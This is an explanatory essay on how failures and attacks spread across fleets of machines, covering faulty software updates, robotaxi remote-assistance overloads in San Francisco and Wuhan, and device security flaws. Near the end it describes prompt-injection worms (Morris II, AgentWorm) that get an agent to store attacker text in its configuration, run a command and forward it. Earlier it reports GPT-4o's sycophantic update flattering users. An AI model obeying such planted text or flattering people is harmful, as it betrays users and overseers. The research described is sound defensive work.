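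An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but the engineers took more than two hours, until 13:37, to become confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped production of new files at 14:24 and had an old one in place worldwide by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the company's own security systems had kept staff from reaching some of the tools they needed.

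Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The newer one stopped with errors. The older one kept working but gave every request a score of zero, marking it as a bot, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away human visitors. Running two versions didn't prevent the failure because both depended on the same file.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI tested its update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, on a small group of users and still missed the problem. The update combined several changes, including some intended to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training.

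OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the model before release. The model generally did well on tests of its abilities and behaviour, and it passed safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. OpenAI decided to rely on the favourable results despite the testers' unease.

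The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem without new weights by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid introducing new faults.

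The people in the A/B test presumably saw the same flattery as later users. But OpenAI was measuring whether they approved of the model, and people tend to approve of flattery, so a larger test would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. Testing each change separately might not have helped either. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

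### A Jeep that lost power

A bad update is more dangerous in a moving machine. On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent some hybrid Wranglers an update for the infotainment system, which runs the screen and audio. Owners soon reported suddenly losing power while driving, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer filed with NHTSA, describes an example of this mechanism. The updated software ran on the telematics module, which connects the car to the network. Incomplete communication between this module and the processor that controls the hybrid drive could make the processor restart, causing the car to lose power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles. Customers had been contacting the manufacturer since 10 October. It opened an investigation on 14 October, by which time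 NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints and telephoned the company. The manufacturer knew of no crashes or injuries. As an interim fix, it stopped the power losses by changing a back-end setting.

Any module that exchanges data with a car's drive system can affect it, so tests need to cover the whole car. An engineer testing a new screen menu may not think to check whether the car keeps moving. The table compares the four cases.

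| Case | What the company staged | What reached everyone quickly | Time until the company noticed | Time until it withdrew or contained the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Sensor code | Content file | Less than 78 minutes | 78 minutes, with repairs for another ten days |
| Cloudflare, November | Traffic software and the database change | Feature file | 3 minutes | About 3 hours |
| GPT-4o | A small A/B test | The full release, over two days | About 3 days | About 5 days |
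| Jeep | Not reported | Not reported | 4 days | Within a week |

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could see crashes and errors in their own data within minutes. OpenAI needed days to notice its problem. So did Jeep's maker, which began to investigate only after many owners had complained.

### How long a trial has to run

The size of a trial determines which faults it can reveal. Suppose an update causes a fault at a rate of r per machine-hour. The chance that one machine gets through an hour without the fault is about 1 − r. Over T hours of operation, added up across all the machines in the trial, the chance of no fault is about (1 − r)ᵀ, which is close to exp(−rT). The trial therefore reveals the fault with probability

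1 − exp(−rT)

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and 50 vehicles run the update for 24 hours, T is 1,200 hours and rT is 0.12, so the trial has only an 11% chance of revealing the fault. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running around the clock, the same fault would appear more than twice a day. A 95% chance of detection requires an rT of about 3, or about 30,000 hours.

| Trial | Total hours | Chance of seeing the fault |
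|---|---|---|
| 50 vehicles for 1 day | 1,200 | 11% |
| 50 vehicles for 1 week | 8,400 | 57% |
| 50 vehicles for 25 days | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1,250 vehicles for 1 day | 30,000 | 95% |

A larger trial group reveals faults sooner but exposes more people if the update is badly broken. Operators can reduce this problem by expanding the group in steps. Running ten vehicles for an hour would reveal a fault that stops every machine right away. If those ten keep running, a group of 250 can then collect 30,000 hours in five days. A developer that releases a new model every five hours, as Cursor does, can't wait that long, so it needs very many users in each trial or has to accept that rarer faults will get through.

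The formula assumes that the trial group meets the same conditions as the fleet. If a fault appears only on ice and the trial takes place in Phoenix, r is zero there, and a longer trial won't reveal it. Waymo's school bus fault may be a milder example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* ties the fault to software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025, but the first event in its chronology is from 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. School buses pick up children only at certain hours, so a fleet can drive for a long time between relevant encounters.

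### Why gradual changes are harder to catch

The 30,000 hours are enough only if one occurrence reveals the fault. A computer that crashes on loading a file clearly has a problem. If a car brakes hard after an update, the update may not be the cause, because cars sometimes braked hard before it. Engineers then have to find out whether the rate of hard braking has changed, which takes much more data.

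Suppose one kind of dangerous manoeuvre already happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, and an update makes it 10% more frequent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, a company would need about 16 million hours with the old version and another 16 million with the new one. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would need almost two years for each version. If the update doubled the rate, the company would need about 235,000 hours with each version, which is still almost eight times as many as it would need to detect a fault that nobody had seen before.

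Developers can learn more from a trial by measuring something that happens more often, such as the distance a car leaves when it passes a cyclist. But they have to think of the right measure beforehand. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't yet made their work part of the release tests.

Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates makes a behaviour 2% more common, and engineers compare every version only with the one before it, no single comparison looks alarming. By the tenth update, the behaviour is 22% more common. Engineers can catch this by comparing every new version with the same old one.

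Another precaution is to let people stop a release because something seems wrong, even when the measurements look good. OpenAI has since committed to this. It will cause some false alarms, since expert testers are sometimes uneasy about things that turn out to be harmless. For a chatbot, a false alarm usually delays the release by a few days. The decision is harder when the update also closes a security hole.

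### Patching quickly or rolling out slowly

If a company takes a week to release a security patch, attackers have that week to exploit the flaw. But if it sends the patch to every machine at once, a mistake in the patch can do more damage than the attackers would have done.

Cloudflare ran into this conflict on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the feature-file outage. A serious security flaw had come to light in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To protect its customers, Cloudflare began gradually rolling out a change that raised the amount of data its filter could inspect in each request from 128 KB to 1 MB (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch, using a system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

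Nobody had used the kill switch on that kind of rule before, and using it triggered a bug that had been in the older traffic software for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. The outage came from a change that looked harmless, not the risky-looking one that the engineers had handled carefully. Cloudflare had been building a safer way to release settings since November but hadn't finished it.

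A rough calculation can help a company choose between patching all its machines at once and patching them gradually. Suppose 1,000 machines have a security hole and attackers take over 0.1% of the unpatched ones every hour. If the company patches the fleet at a steady pace over 24 hours, attackers take over about 12 machines. If it patches everything at once, they take over none, but suppose there is a 5% chance that the patch disables the whole fleet. The expected loss is then 50 machines, so the gradual rollout is better as long as the company catches a bad patch early. If the attackers work ten times as fast, they take over about 111 machines during the gradual rollout, and patching everything at once is better. The expected losses are equal when attackers take over roughly 0.4% of the unpatched machines an hour.

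Companies rarely know either number well. The calculation also counts a hijacked machine and a disabled one as equal losses. For an office computer that may be about right, but a hijacked car could be far worse than one that won't start.

But the conflict is smaller than it looks, because the worst faults often appear immediately. In December, the bad setting reached the whole network within a minute, and automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident two minutes later. Sending the setting to only 1% of servers for ten minutes would probably have revealed the mistake, provided that those servers ran the older software with the affected rules. Few attackers could have done much with the extra ten minutes. Finding subtle faults requires trials of days or weeks, but a company can release an urgent patch after a short trial and keep looking for them afterwards.

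Machines can also have safeguards against a bad file. According to Cloudflare, its systems now keep using the last good configuration if they can't read a new one, and most configuration changes go out in steps with automatic rollback. The company finished this work in spring 2026. A robot could likewise store its old policy and return to it if a new one fails a self-test. Falling back works only for faults the machine can recognise, so it would have helped CrowdStrike's customers much more than ChatGPT's users.

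### Recalls over the air and in the workshop

The strongest evidence for the benefits of over-the-air updates comes from car recalls. If a repair has to be done in a workshop, the owner must read the recall letter, make an appointment and give up the car for a few hours, and many never do. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls from 2010 to 2022. By the fifth quarterly report after the repair became available, owners had brought in only 61% of the vehicles recalled by the major manufacturers.

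The share of recalled vehicles that get repaired depends on their age and on how soon a repair is available. For recalls from 2018 to 2022 in which no vehicle was more than three years old, the rate was 84%. About 80% of vehicles were repaired when a repair was available within 60 days, compared with about 50% when it took a year to become available.

An update over the network requires much less of the owner. According to NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, Tesla's three largest recalls on the list, which the company handled with software updates, were 99.3%, 96.5% and 98.3% complete after eight quarters. Two smaller Tesla recalls that needed work on the car itself reached 87.4% and 74.3%.

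NHTSA warns against comparing recalls, because they differ in subject, vehicle age and parts supply. Teslas are also newer than the average car, so the 61% figure overstates the advantage. The largest of the three Tesla recalls covered about 1.1 million vehicles. Even at the 84% rate for newer vehicles, about 175,000 of those Teslas would still have had the defect, compared with fewer than 8,000 at 99.3%.

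Robotaxi operators can do better still, because they own the cars and don't need anyone's consent to update them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo had the repaired school-bus software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, weeks before it filed the recall.

However, a completion rate measures only how many machines received the repair, and the repair may be inadequate. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 illegal passes by Waymo cars as of January 2026, some of them after the update. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents from 12 and 14 January. It has not yet determined the cause, so the later violations may come from a different fault.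 Either way, children were still at risk from the same kind of behaviour after the recall had reached 100% completion.

NHTSA officials have told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that over-the-air updates can fix the defects in a growing number of recalls. Yet the regulator puts these recalls in its "high risk" category, which it uses to identify recalls that need closer attention. The category also includes recalls that involve air bags or more than 150,000 light vehicles.

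### Control of the update channel

Anyone who can sign an update and send it to a fleet can decide how every machine in that fleet behaves. The machines install the new software themselves, so there is no need to take them over one by one. An intruder with the private key or a dishonest employee would have the same power as the maker. A signature check would not stop either of them, because the malicious update would carry a valid signature.

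Companies often can update their systems in ways that they don't protect as update channels. Jeep's maker changed its cars' behaviour through a back-end setting, and OpenAI changed its model's behaviour with a few lines in the system prompt. Both did so to protect people. But a company that requires signatures and staged rollouts only for software packages would let anyone with access to the right internal tool change settings and prompts without those checks.

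Companies usually protect a private key by keeping it in a device that can sign packages but never reveals the key, and by requiring at least two people to approve each signature. Machines can also reject any version older than the one they have, which stops an attacker from resending an old package with a valid signature and a known security hole. This check also blocks legitimate rollbacks, so the company has to release the old software again under a new version number.

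Additional access controls also make emergencies harder to handle, as Cloudflare's engineers found when they couldn't reach their own tools. The company has since set up backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. That should shorten the next outage, but it also gives intruders more routes they could try.

Customers can keep some control over updates. A hospital that uses CrowdStrike can now wait to install a new content file until other organisations have run it. This is sensible for the hospital, but it delays the new protection, and if every customer waited, nobody would discover the faults. Robot owners can also insist on limits that no update can change, such as mechanical stops on a caged robot's joints.

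## When many machines depend on one remote service

A robotaxi with the right software may still need outside help. If its software can't determine whether a junction is safe to cross, the car can send a request to a person in an operations centre, who looks at the scene and sends back advice. This remote assistance lets a few people serve thousands of cars, as long as the requests come at different times. In San Francisco in December 2025, too many cars requested help at once. In Wuhan three months later, around 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic on the same evening, and by September their operator had still not explained why.

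### What the car decides and what it asks

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. The replies include letters from Aurora (2026), a driverless-truck company, and from Waymo.

A Waymo car does all its steering, braking and collision avoidance on board. It sends a request to remote agents when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could proceed confidently. An available agent with the right training takes the request. The task may range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car follows or rejects the advice, and the agent moves on to a request from another car. According to Waymo's letter, agents answer in seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an answer arrives.

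Because the agents don't watch particular cars, a small team is usually enough. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. These delays would be a serious problem if the agents steered the cars, but they matter much less for advice that the car checks against its own sensors.

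A car may get no answer because the connection has failed or because the agents are busy. If the connection fails, a Waymo car can drive on by itself until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Aurora's trucks should do something similar if nobody answers for either reason. But in December 2025, a Waymo car with a working connection asked about a junction and waited for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) describes this as a cautious design that relies on agents usually answering promptly. A car could therefore be left waiting in the road when agents are busy, even though it would presumably have pulled over if the connection had failed.

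Remote agents can also give wrong answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That protection is weakest when a car most needs help, because a car that doesn't understand a scene may not recognise a bad answer.

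### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some, the car first requested confirmation from a remote agent that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

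The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and Waymo reports no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars and returning them to depots more quickly.

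Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, overstates the number of cars when it describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way.

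The city's emergency services have a less favourable record of the evening. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department:

- At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
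- At about 5:40 pm, a Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Another unit had already reached the scene.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Immobilised Waymo cars also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars in all, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. SFMTA believes the true numbers are higher, because staff were too busy to write everything down.

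Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, offered three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The outage might have cut the wireless link, the cars might have rejected every suggestion they received, or Waymo might have managed an overload of requests badly. Waymo's later account supports the third explanation, or at least a shortage of agents, but outsiders can't check it against the record of requests. The account also doesn't explain the car at the substation, which was in the firefighters' way more than two hours before the surge.

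Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent failure of the cars' software. This fits most of the evidence, as the software did what Waymo designed it to do. But that design included the rule that made a car wait at the junction, so better management alone would not have removed the weakness.

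### What Waymo fixed and what it kept secret

Waymo has since added an alert to tell staff when requests about dead signals suddenly rise. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out and tell the cars, which then need to ask about fewer junctions. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the company also promised an open line of communication for large events.

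Waymo was slower to release figures. At a regulator's conference on 9 January, its representative declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline because of "trade secret" concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed a timeline and the number of stops, but not how many different cars had stalled. At the March hearing, it still declined to reveal how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it has for each vehicle, and when it would add capacity. Its February figures give a rough ratio of operators to vehicles, but this may not match the staffing on the night of the blackout.

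The total stopped time depends heavily on the missing durations. The 1,593 stops would add up to about 53 hours if they averaged two minutes each, and about 266 hours if they averaged ten. The city also has no list of where the stops happened, so it can't tell how many were near a hospital or a fire station.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Whether a backlog forms depends largely on that rate and on how quickly the agents can handle requests.

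### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose 1,000 cars share operators who can clear 240 requests an hour, for example four people who each need a minute per request. A car that has asked for help stands still until somebody answers. Write s for the number of stuck cars and r for the number of requests that each moving car makes in an hour. While there is a queue, its length changes at the rate

ds/dt = r(1,000 − s) − 240

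Suppose r is 0.1 on an ordinary day. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, which keep the operators busy 42% of the time. Several requests may arrive together, but the queue soon clears.

In a blackout, let r rise to 1. The fleet now makes 1,000 requests in the first hour if every car keeps moving, so the queue at first grows by 760 cars an hour. It then grows more slowly, because a stuck car makes no new requests. With t in hours, the solution is

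s = 760(1 − e⁻ᵗ)

After 30 minutes, about 300 cars are stuck, and the number gradually approaches 760. At that level, the 240 cars still moving make requests as fast as the operators can clear them. A car that joins the queue at the 30-minute mark waits about 75 minutes for an answer, although the operators are working as fast as they did in the morning.

The backlog also lasts longer than the power outage that caused it. If the power returns after an hour, r drops back to 0.1, but about 480 cars are already stuck. Because the operators must answer new requests as well as old ones, they need almost three more hours to clear the queue. San Francisco's reports of stranded cars likewise peaked after the service had stopped, although the city's figures don't show how much of that was due to a backlog.

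Smaller outages give little warning of this overload. If only 100 of the 1,000 cars are in the outage area, the fleet starts with 190 requests an hour and the operators keep up. With 200 cars there, it starts with 280 requests an hour and a backlog forms. *Saturation*, a Surfing Complexity blog post about the San Francisco blackout, similarly argues that overload is easy to overlook because it appears only under unusual demand. The post adds that a company can rent more computers from a cloud provider at short notice but can't do the same with trained operators.

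The example is too simple for estimating what happened in San Francisco. Real cars often resolve their own requests, which shortens the queue. But a stuck car can block others, which may then send requests too.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan, China, began to receive reports at 8:57 pm that robotaxis were blocking roads. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the police found no injuries and attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure. Estimates range from 80 to more than 100 cars. Some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, and TechNode reports several rear-end collisions.

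One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when the car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that calls to customer service went unanswered and that, after about 30 minutes, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

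The cause has not been established. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and the back end was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The recorded message is consistent with this, but it could have been a standard announcement. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, states as fact that the cars lost their cloud connection, but names no source. City officials promised in April to publish the results of their investigation. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its repairs by early September.

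If Zhu is right, the two cities had different problems. In San Francisco the cars could reach the operations centre, but its staff were overloaded. In Wuhan the cars would have lost contact, so more operators would not have helped. The cars would have needed to be able to leave the traffic lane by themselves, which Zhu also thought they should have done.

The Chinese government's response affected the whole industry. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes a meeting at which three government agencies told cities with robotaxis to review their own safety. The government also stopped issuing new permits, which prevented companies from enlarging their fleets, starting trials or entering more cities, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg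 News reports* (2026). Reuters could not confirm Bloomberg's report.

The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that the review ended in late June and some cities gradually began to issue permits again. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* lists Momenta among the first companies to receive one, for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's cars returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan in August. One operator's unexplained failure had held back competitors for about three months, even though their cars had kept running.

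### The limits of the safe stop

SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state an automated vehicle reaches when it can't finish a trip. Stopping is often a good choice for a single car, since a stationary car can't run into anybody and other drivers can usually go around it.

Smith wants the standard to set a minimum that a vehicle must achieve before its stop counts as this condition. A car that pulls off the road while it waits for advice would meet the usual idea of level 4 automation, in which the vehicle deals with its own difficulties. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith says it arguably belongs in level 3, where the system can depend on a person to take over. By this test, a company could not count a stop in the middle of a junction as safe just because the car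 was no longer moving.

A floor would help even if only one car stopped, but the number of stopped cars also matters. On a street with two lanes in one direction, a stopped robotaxi blocks one lane. If each lane is blocked 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are blocked 0.01% of the time. With 30 times as many stopped cars, each lane is blocked 30% of the time and both are blocked 9% of the time, so an ambulance is unable to get through 900 times as often. In a real outage, stops are not independent because cars wait behind each other, so the street could be blocked even more often.

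Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request as a separate problem. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, an agent might advise a car that can't move while the car blocking it waits for an answer.

A stop can also put the passengers at risk. Lu's car stood still in fast traffic on an elevated road, and getting out might have been more dangerous than staying inside. Police and tow trucks had to deal with dozens of other cars at the same time. A safety engineer assessing a single stop on an ordinary evening would probably have assumed that help would arrive in minutes.

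### What would help

The queue example gives a rough comparison of the remedies. Each row below changes one thing from the start of the blackout.

| Change | Cars stuck after 30 minutes | Number stuck if the blackout lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 760 |
| Twice as many operators | 205 | 520 |
| Half of the cars parked safely beforehand | 102 | 260 |
| Stuck cars find their own way after 10 minutes on average | 105 | 109 |
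| Cars ask one fifth as often | no lasting backlog | no lasting backlog |

Giving the cars more authority to proceed has the largest effect, because it reduces the number of requests or lets cars leave the queue without help. But Waymo introduced its checks to stop cars from entering junctions when they shouldn't, and removing them could cause crashes. The 7,000 crossings on the day of the blackout are limited evidence that the cars can do without confirmation, because Waymo's account doesn't separate out the crossings that an agent had confirmed. A compromise is to let a car that has waited too long pull over or clear the junction at low speed, but not continue its trip.

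Extra operators preserve the human check but are expensive. Preventing any backlog in the example would require enough operators to clear 1,000 requests an hour, ten times as many as on an ordinary day, and most of them would usually have nothing to do. A company that works in many cities can share its operators among them, which makes a local blackout easier to handle. Sharing helps much less if a faulty update causes cars in every city to need help on the same day. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its operators' workload in real time and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. This limits the number of requests, provided the company acts before the cars are stuck.

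A fleet-wide message can reduce requests within moments, as Waymo's new blackout notice should. Suppose staff in the example send one after 30 minutes and it brings r back to 0.1. If it affects only new requests, the operators still need almost two hours to clear the 300 cars already waiting, so the message should also tell those cars what to do. But such a message is a kind of update, and there may be no time to roll it out in stages. If staff mark the wrong area or give bad instructions, all the cars receive the same mistake.

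Each message also covers only the emergency that somebody prepared for. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A message about dead traffic lights would not have helped the cars that ran out of power. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused jams on flooded streets during a storm on 18 November. This time Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The smaller fleet presumably meant that fewer cars could get stuck, but blackouts are rarely forecast.

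Manual removal is the last resort. San Francisco firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If that fails, the company can release the car for them to drive. This is reasonable for one car, but it takes firefighters away from the fire. The company's crews have to get through the same traffic as everyone else. If 20 crews could each move two cars an hour, they would need 19 hours to remove the 760 cars in the example. Waymo and city officials agreed at the March hearing that the company had relied too much on first responders.

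SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a company responds badly to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could disable the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, so that neither operators nor fleet-wide messages could reach the cars, and damaged roads would slow the removal crews. The cars would then have to rely on their onboard systems. A Chinese draft standard completed in June 2026 would require automated vehicles to cope by themselves when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. One way to test this would be to disconnect a few dozen cars in ordinary traffic, with a safety driver in each, and record where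 they stop.

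## How an attack spreads from one machine to many

An operator can send one message from its back-end computers to hundreds of stuck cars, and an intruder who controls those computers could strand the cars just as quickly. The attack doesn't have to spread from car to car. A compromised robot or AI agent can also attack another one directly. A defence that works well against one route may do little against the other.

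### One token, 7,000 vacuum cleaners

In February 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to use a video-game controller to steer his new robot vacuum, a Romo made by the Chinese drone company DJI. With the help of an AI coding tool, he worked out how the Romo's app communicates with DJI's servers and wrote his own program to do the same. The program logged in with his vacuum's access token, which is meant to prove that a customer may use a particular device. About 7,000 Romos in 24 countries then began responding to him as their operator, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026).

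The server checked that the token was genuine, but not which vacuums it covered. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages from other people's machines. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Azdoufal could also have watched live video from strangers' homes and switched on the microphones. DJI replied that its connections were encrypted. They were, but encryption only stops outsiders from reading messages in transit, and DJI's server was sending these messages to a customer whose token it had accepted.

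Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. DJI said it had already found the problem in late January, and it released automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. The first patch missed some servers, so thousands of vacuums were still sending data to Azdoufal after a spokesperson had called the flaw fixed. In a letter described by TechSpot, DJI said very few people had used the flaw and nearly all of them were security researchers. Because the missing check was on the servers, DJI could protect every vacuum without the owners having to do anything.

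The Romo case mainly threatened people's privacy, but the same kind of flaw can let a stranger control a machine with blades. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the computer security company IOActive, describes tests of a robot lawnmower whose maker had given every unit the same login details. Starting with only the product's name and access to one lawnmower, an AI security tool reached the maker's servers, found 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could command any of them. People guided the tool, however, and stepped in when it reached the servers.

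### The Jeep demonstration of 2015

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from several miles away while a *Wired* journalist was driving it on a highway. They operated the radio and wipers, then disabled the accelerator. They got in through the entertainment system, which was connected to a mobile network, and they could have reached other vulnerable cars across the United States through the same network.

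Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. It couldn't send the repair over the network, so it mailed owners a USB stick or had a dealer install the new software. The mobile carrier blocked the connection that Miller and Valasek had used, which protected cars whose owners never installed the update. They pointed out that an infected car could search for others and infect them. The researchers didn't build such a worm, and they attacked only cars they had permission to use.

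### A flaw that might pass between robots

A decade later, researchers made a similar claim about robots from Unitree, a Chinese company that sells four-legged robots and humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that on 20 September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth link that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. Unitree had built the same encryption keys into all the robots, and anyone nearby who knew them could take full control of one. The official record of the flaw, CVE Program's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), lists two four-legged models and two humanoids that share the faulty software.

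Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. Their published demonstration showed that outsiders could run commands on a robot, but it only made the robot restart. The spread between robots was an inference, though a plausible one, since the robots have Bluetooth radios that an attacker in full control could presumably use. However, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, answered "no" in the CVE record to whether attackers could automate the attack, without giving a reason.

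*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a later survey, still treats the worm as a possibility, not something that has happened. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* calls an outbreak unlikely because the robots have different software versions and settings and are often far apart. Distance varies by owner, however, and an infected robot dog in a warehouse with 30 others might reach all of them, while one kept alone in a house would have none nearby to infect.

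The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners in the meantime to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network.

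### Prompts that copy themselves

AI agents that read each other's messages can infect each other without radios or shared encryption keys. A prompt injection becomes a worm if the planted text also gets the agent to pass it on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes an early example called Morris II, in which an e-mail made an AI assistant leak data and forward the same text to the next assistant. The study also found that ten of the 15 academic designs it examined for AI trading systems pass free text between agents, which gives such a prompt a way to spread.

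In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents. A message gets an agent to copy the worm's text into its configuration file. The agent loads this file every time it starts, so after each restart it runs the attacker's command and passes the text on to other agents in its chat channels. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the agent stored the text, ran the command and passed the text on.

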